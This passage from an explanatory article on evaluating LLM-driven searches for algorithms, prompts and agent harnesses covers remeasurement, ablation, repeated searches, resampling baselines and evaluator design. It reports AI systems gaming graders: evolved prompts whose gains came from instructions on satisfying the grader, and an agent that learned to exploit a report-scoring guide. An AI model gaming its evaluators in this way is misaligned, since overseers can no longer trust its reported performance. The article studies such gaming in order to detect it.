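After the search ends, the winner should be measured again, ideally from a clean build with new seeds and no stored results. Zeng and colleagues remeasured every version of the agent's instructions from 16 searches on Terminal-Bench, half using GEPA and half using SkillOpt-Lite. The searches had used one attempt per task for each version, and the reported gains grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points. With eight new attempts per task, the gains were between −3.2 and +0.4 points. The tasks were the same in both measurements, so luck in single attempts was enough to produce the whole reported gain.

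Some gains hold up under repeated runs. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) tested the winners of four methods that evolve an agent's *harness*, the code and instructions around its language model. Each winner was run eight times on a banking benchmark, where the original harness scored 27.4 percent. Two winners scored 5.4 and 5.2 points higher, about three standard errors. The other two differed from the original by +0.8 and −1.2 points, less than one standard error. With only one run of each harness, the noise in the difference between two scores would have been four to five points, making the real gains hard to tell from luck.

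Google Cloud also recommends running the winning function twice on the same input and checking that the outputs match. This catches programs that guess randomly and scored well by luck. An algorithm that is meant to use random numbers needs a fixed seed for this check.

Testing on new workloads shows where the gain applies. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 evolved a harness on three systems-optimization tasks. The gains carried over to other systems tasks and to another model, but not to unrelated kinds of tasks. A harder test is to change the scale, as Karpathy did when he applied autoresearch's edits to a larger model. For a program scored on speed, the obvious test is to run it on a different type of processor.

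The number of seeds matters in these tests too. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports evolved learning algorithms for nine simulated movement tasks, with three seeds per task. Six of the nine gains over the strong algorithms the search started from were smaller than the combined standard deviation between seeds. With three seeds on each side, a gain equal to that standard deviation is only 1.7 standard errors, so most of the nine results are inconclusive individually.

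### Finding the change that matters

A winning program usually contains many edits. Removing them one at a time shows which ones help, and doing so improved the record in the nanoGPT experiment. If ten edits contribute equally to a 5 percent saving, each saves about half a percent. With 2 percent noise, separating that difference from zero takes 128 runs per version, or about 1,400 runs for the full program and the ten versions with one edit removed.

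Removing edits one at a time can also mislead when two edits have the same effect. Removing either one makes no difference, but removing both would lose the gain. Adding one edit at a time to the original reveals the overlap.

Zeng and colleagues used the second test to audit large published gains from evolved prompts and skills. They looked for the one-sentence instruction that seemed most responsible for each gain and added only that to the original prompt. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, this instruction recovered a median of 90 percent of the gain. It typically described how to satisfy the grader, for instance by writing the answer in the only format it accepted. After they repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

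Correct formatting is useful if the user's software needs that format. But it doesn't make the model better at the task, and a person could have written the sentence without a search.

Finally, the team can check whether many of the best candidates fall just inside a deadline or a tolerance. Some of them may have passed by luck, although a good program often uses all the time it is allowed. Running those candidates again helps to tell them apart, because the lucky ones will often fail. If the limit is a numerical tolerance, the team can make it ten times smaller and see whether the gain shrinks too.

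### Repeating the whole search

Confirming the winner shows that one program is better, but not that the search method would find such a program again. Oved and colleagues ran three strategies 40 times each, for 200 iterations, on five tasks. On Cloudcast, the task of copying data between clouds, EvoX had the worst average result from a single search but the best result when they kept the best of 40 searches, while OpenEvolve fell from second place to last.

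Neither ranking is wrong, because a strategy with erratic results does well when the user can run it many times. A paper that reports one search per strategy may therefore name the wrong winner for a team with a larger budget. The best way to divide a budget also varied. On a task that places models on processors, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 searches of 196 iterations each, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 searches of 22 iterations each.

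Few teams can repeat a search 40 times. In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026), each task took four days on 16 graphics processors and about 2,500 dollars in language model fees, and the variation between runs has not been measured. Repeating a task 20 times would have cost about 50,000 dollars in model fees alone. *Algorithmic algorithm development with LLMs* (2026) used smaller problems and an open model, which made 20 repeats per setting feasible. Individual searches varied a great deal, but some patterns appeared across the whole set.

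Repeats should also vary conditions that ought not to matter, such as the order of the tasks. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that let a web-browsing agent write notes after each task and use them in later ones. They ran every experiment three times on three benchmarks, then repeated the experiments on two of the benchmarks with the tasks in random order.

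ReasoningBank, the better method, raised the success rate on the WebArena benchmark by 1.5 points when the tasks were in their usual order, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). It lowered the rate by 4.5 points when the tasks were in random order. The usual order happens to start with easy tasks, so the agent collects notes from successes before it attempts the hard ones. Better information about the browser and the tasks removed 31 percent of the loss.

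Ye and colleagues also report that note-taking made results less consistent. The standard deviation between runs rose in 17 of 24 comparisons, and in 11 of them by more than half. With only three runs per setting, this evidence is weaker than it seems, and less convincing than the effect of task order. If note-taking had no effect on consistency and the results were normally distributed, about 7 of 24 comparisons would show a rise of more than half. The chance of 17 or more rises of any size would be about 3 percent, or somewhat higher because the two methods share the same baseline runs.

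*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found a similar dependence when it presented the same five learning episodes in three different orders. A different method ranked first in each order.

### Comparing with plain resampling

A search makes many attempts, which helps even if it learns nothing from them. The natural baseline is to sample the same number of independent solutions from the same language model and keep the best. If this baseline does as well as the search, the elaborate parts of the search added nothing.

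Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. Each method had five attempts per task. *Parallel sampling* makes five independent attempts, *sequential refinement* revises the previous attempt, and *harness evolution* uses the attempts to improve one harness for all tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three models.

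| Method | Without test results | With test results, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |

With test results, harness evolution seems to gain more than 11 points over the original harness, but five attempts without evolution gain more than 14. A single attempt with an evolved harness solves 69.7 percent on average, about 2 points more than one with the original.

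This comparison is a fair test of whether evolution found something that repeated attempts would not. It is a less fair test of usefulness, because parallel sampling needs five attempts on every future task and a way to recognize the right answer, while a better harness would keep helping after the search ended. Wang and colleagues therefore also evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose a version on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2 percent both before and after evolution. With so few test tasks, the experiment could have missed a real gain of several points, but it would probably have detected a gain of 11 points.

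*AutoSaddler* (2026) reports better results on held-out tasks. Its evolved harness raised the success rate from 40 to 50 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 and from 53 to 62 percent on another benchmark, GAIA2. The two studies used different models and search methods, and *AutoSaddler*'s lower starting scores left more room for improvement.

Room for improvement also seems to explain the large gains that Wang and colleagues found on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 games with unknown rules. They let agents revise their own harness while playing. Under the same limit of 2,000 actions, revising the harness raised the score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, compared with refining only the play. The games return detailed feedback after every action, and the agents wrote useful tools, such as one that compares successive screens. Each harness was for a single game,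 so the result doesn't show that the harnesses would transfer to other games.

Simple baselines also do well in searches over code. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found that two simple methods matched or beat existing systems on mathematical bounds, optimization heuristics, machine-learning contests and agent design. In agent design, noisy evaluations led every automated search to choose a design worse than a plain majority vote.

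A comparison between evolutionary search and independent sampling can give both methods the same number of tokens or the same number of evaluations. Evolutionary prompts include earlier programs, so each proposal uses more tokens than an independent one. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that independent sampling can often match evolution with a fraction of the tokens. If running the candidates takes most of the time, though, the number of evaluations is the better measure. In either case, both winners need to be measured again before they are compared.

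### Searching for the evaluator

Building a good evaluator takes so much work that some teams now use automated search for the evaluator too. In their database paper, Cheng and colleagues use an inner loop to search for better algorithms and an outer loop to change the evaluator when its scores disagree with the real database.

They tried this on three problems. For managing the memory buffer, the outer loop improved a simulator, and the resulting policy had a 19.8 percent higher hit rate than the best existing one. For choosing indexes, which help a database find rows quickly, the outer loop replaced inaccurate cost estimates with a more careful way of running queries, and the resulting policy reduced response time by up to 6.3 percent. The largest gain came from rewriting queries into faster equivalents. There, the outer loop chose which queries and rewriting rules to test, and the final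 policy cut response time by a factor of up to 6.8.

The outer loop must optimize for agreement with measurements on the real system rather than for higher scores, because the easiest way to raise scores is to make the test easier. Cheng and colleagues found that the simulator needed several known policies for comparison. With only one, a simulator can match the real hit rate by adjusting a constant and still rank other policies wrongly. They also kept to problems where an algorithm's results are easy to check for correctness.

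Some tasks, such as writing reports, have no real system to measure. For these tasks, *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a metric from small programs that each detect one kind of flaw. The search adjusts the combination of programs until the metric agrees with ten reference examples, then checks it on examples it never uses for tuning. On three kinds of tasks, an agent that improved itself with this metric achieved 88 to 110 percent of the held-out gain it got with correct answers or the best available scoring guide.

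Ten examples are so few that a detector can match them all by chance, so the separate examples are essential. If each example has a yes-or-no answer, a random detector agrees with all ten about once in 1,000 tries, and a search through 1,000 random detectors has a 62 percent chance of finding one that does. Zhang and colleagues also found that without the safeguards tied to the reference examples, the metric became a detector that no longer measured anything useful. At one point the agent learned to exploit the scoring guide for reports. A separate language-model judge detected this, and adding one more detector fixed it.

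Another approach combines many imperfect metrics. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) searched for solvers for 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. Language models wrote 42 scoring functions, and each function's weight depended on how well its ranking agreed with the others, measured by Kendall's τ. On new puzzles with 2,560 variables, a tuned baseline needed more than 38 times as many steps as the leading solver.

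That confirms the solver, but not the advantage of combining metrics. With one fixed expert metric, two identical searches reached puzzles of 2,560 and 640 variables. Searches with the combined metric reached 1,280 and 1,810, both within that range. The researchers also acknowledge that if most of the metrics share the same mistake, they will agree with one another and outvote the few that are right.

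A metric that guides a search has to be checked against evidence the search can't influence, such as timings on the real system or human judgments. For graders based on language models, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing the grader on expert-labeled cases that weren't used to develop it, and making small changes that shouldn't affect the grade, such as reversing the order of two answers. Whenever the evaluator changes, the search also has to rescore the current best program. Otherwise, a new program could score higher only because the test became easier.

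### What a report should state

Published results often leave out what a reader needs to judge them. Zeng and colleagues examined 171 results from nine papers on self-improving agents, in which the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None included an estimate of variance, and only six averaged more than one search. A report on a discovered algorithm should state:

- how many candidates and complete searches the team ran, including abandoned ones, and how much computing they took;
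- which test cases, seeds and machines the search used for selection, and whether anyone changed the evaluator along the way;
- how much the scores of identical copies vary, and what gain a search with no real changes reports;
- the winner's gain in new measurements on unused cases, with its uncertainty and a well-tuned baseline measured alongside it;
- how the other searches ended, as well as the best one;
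- what independent sampling achieves with the same budget;
- which edits produce most of the gain, and on which workloads or machines it disappears;
- how close the winner is to each limit or tolerance, and how often it passes when tested again.
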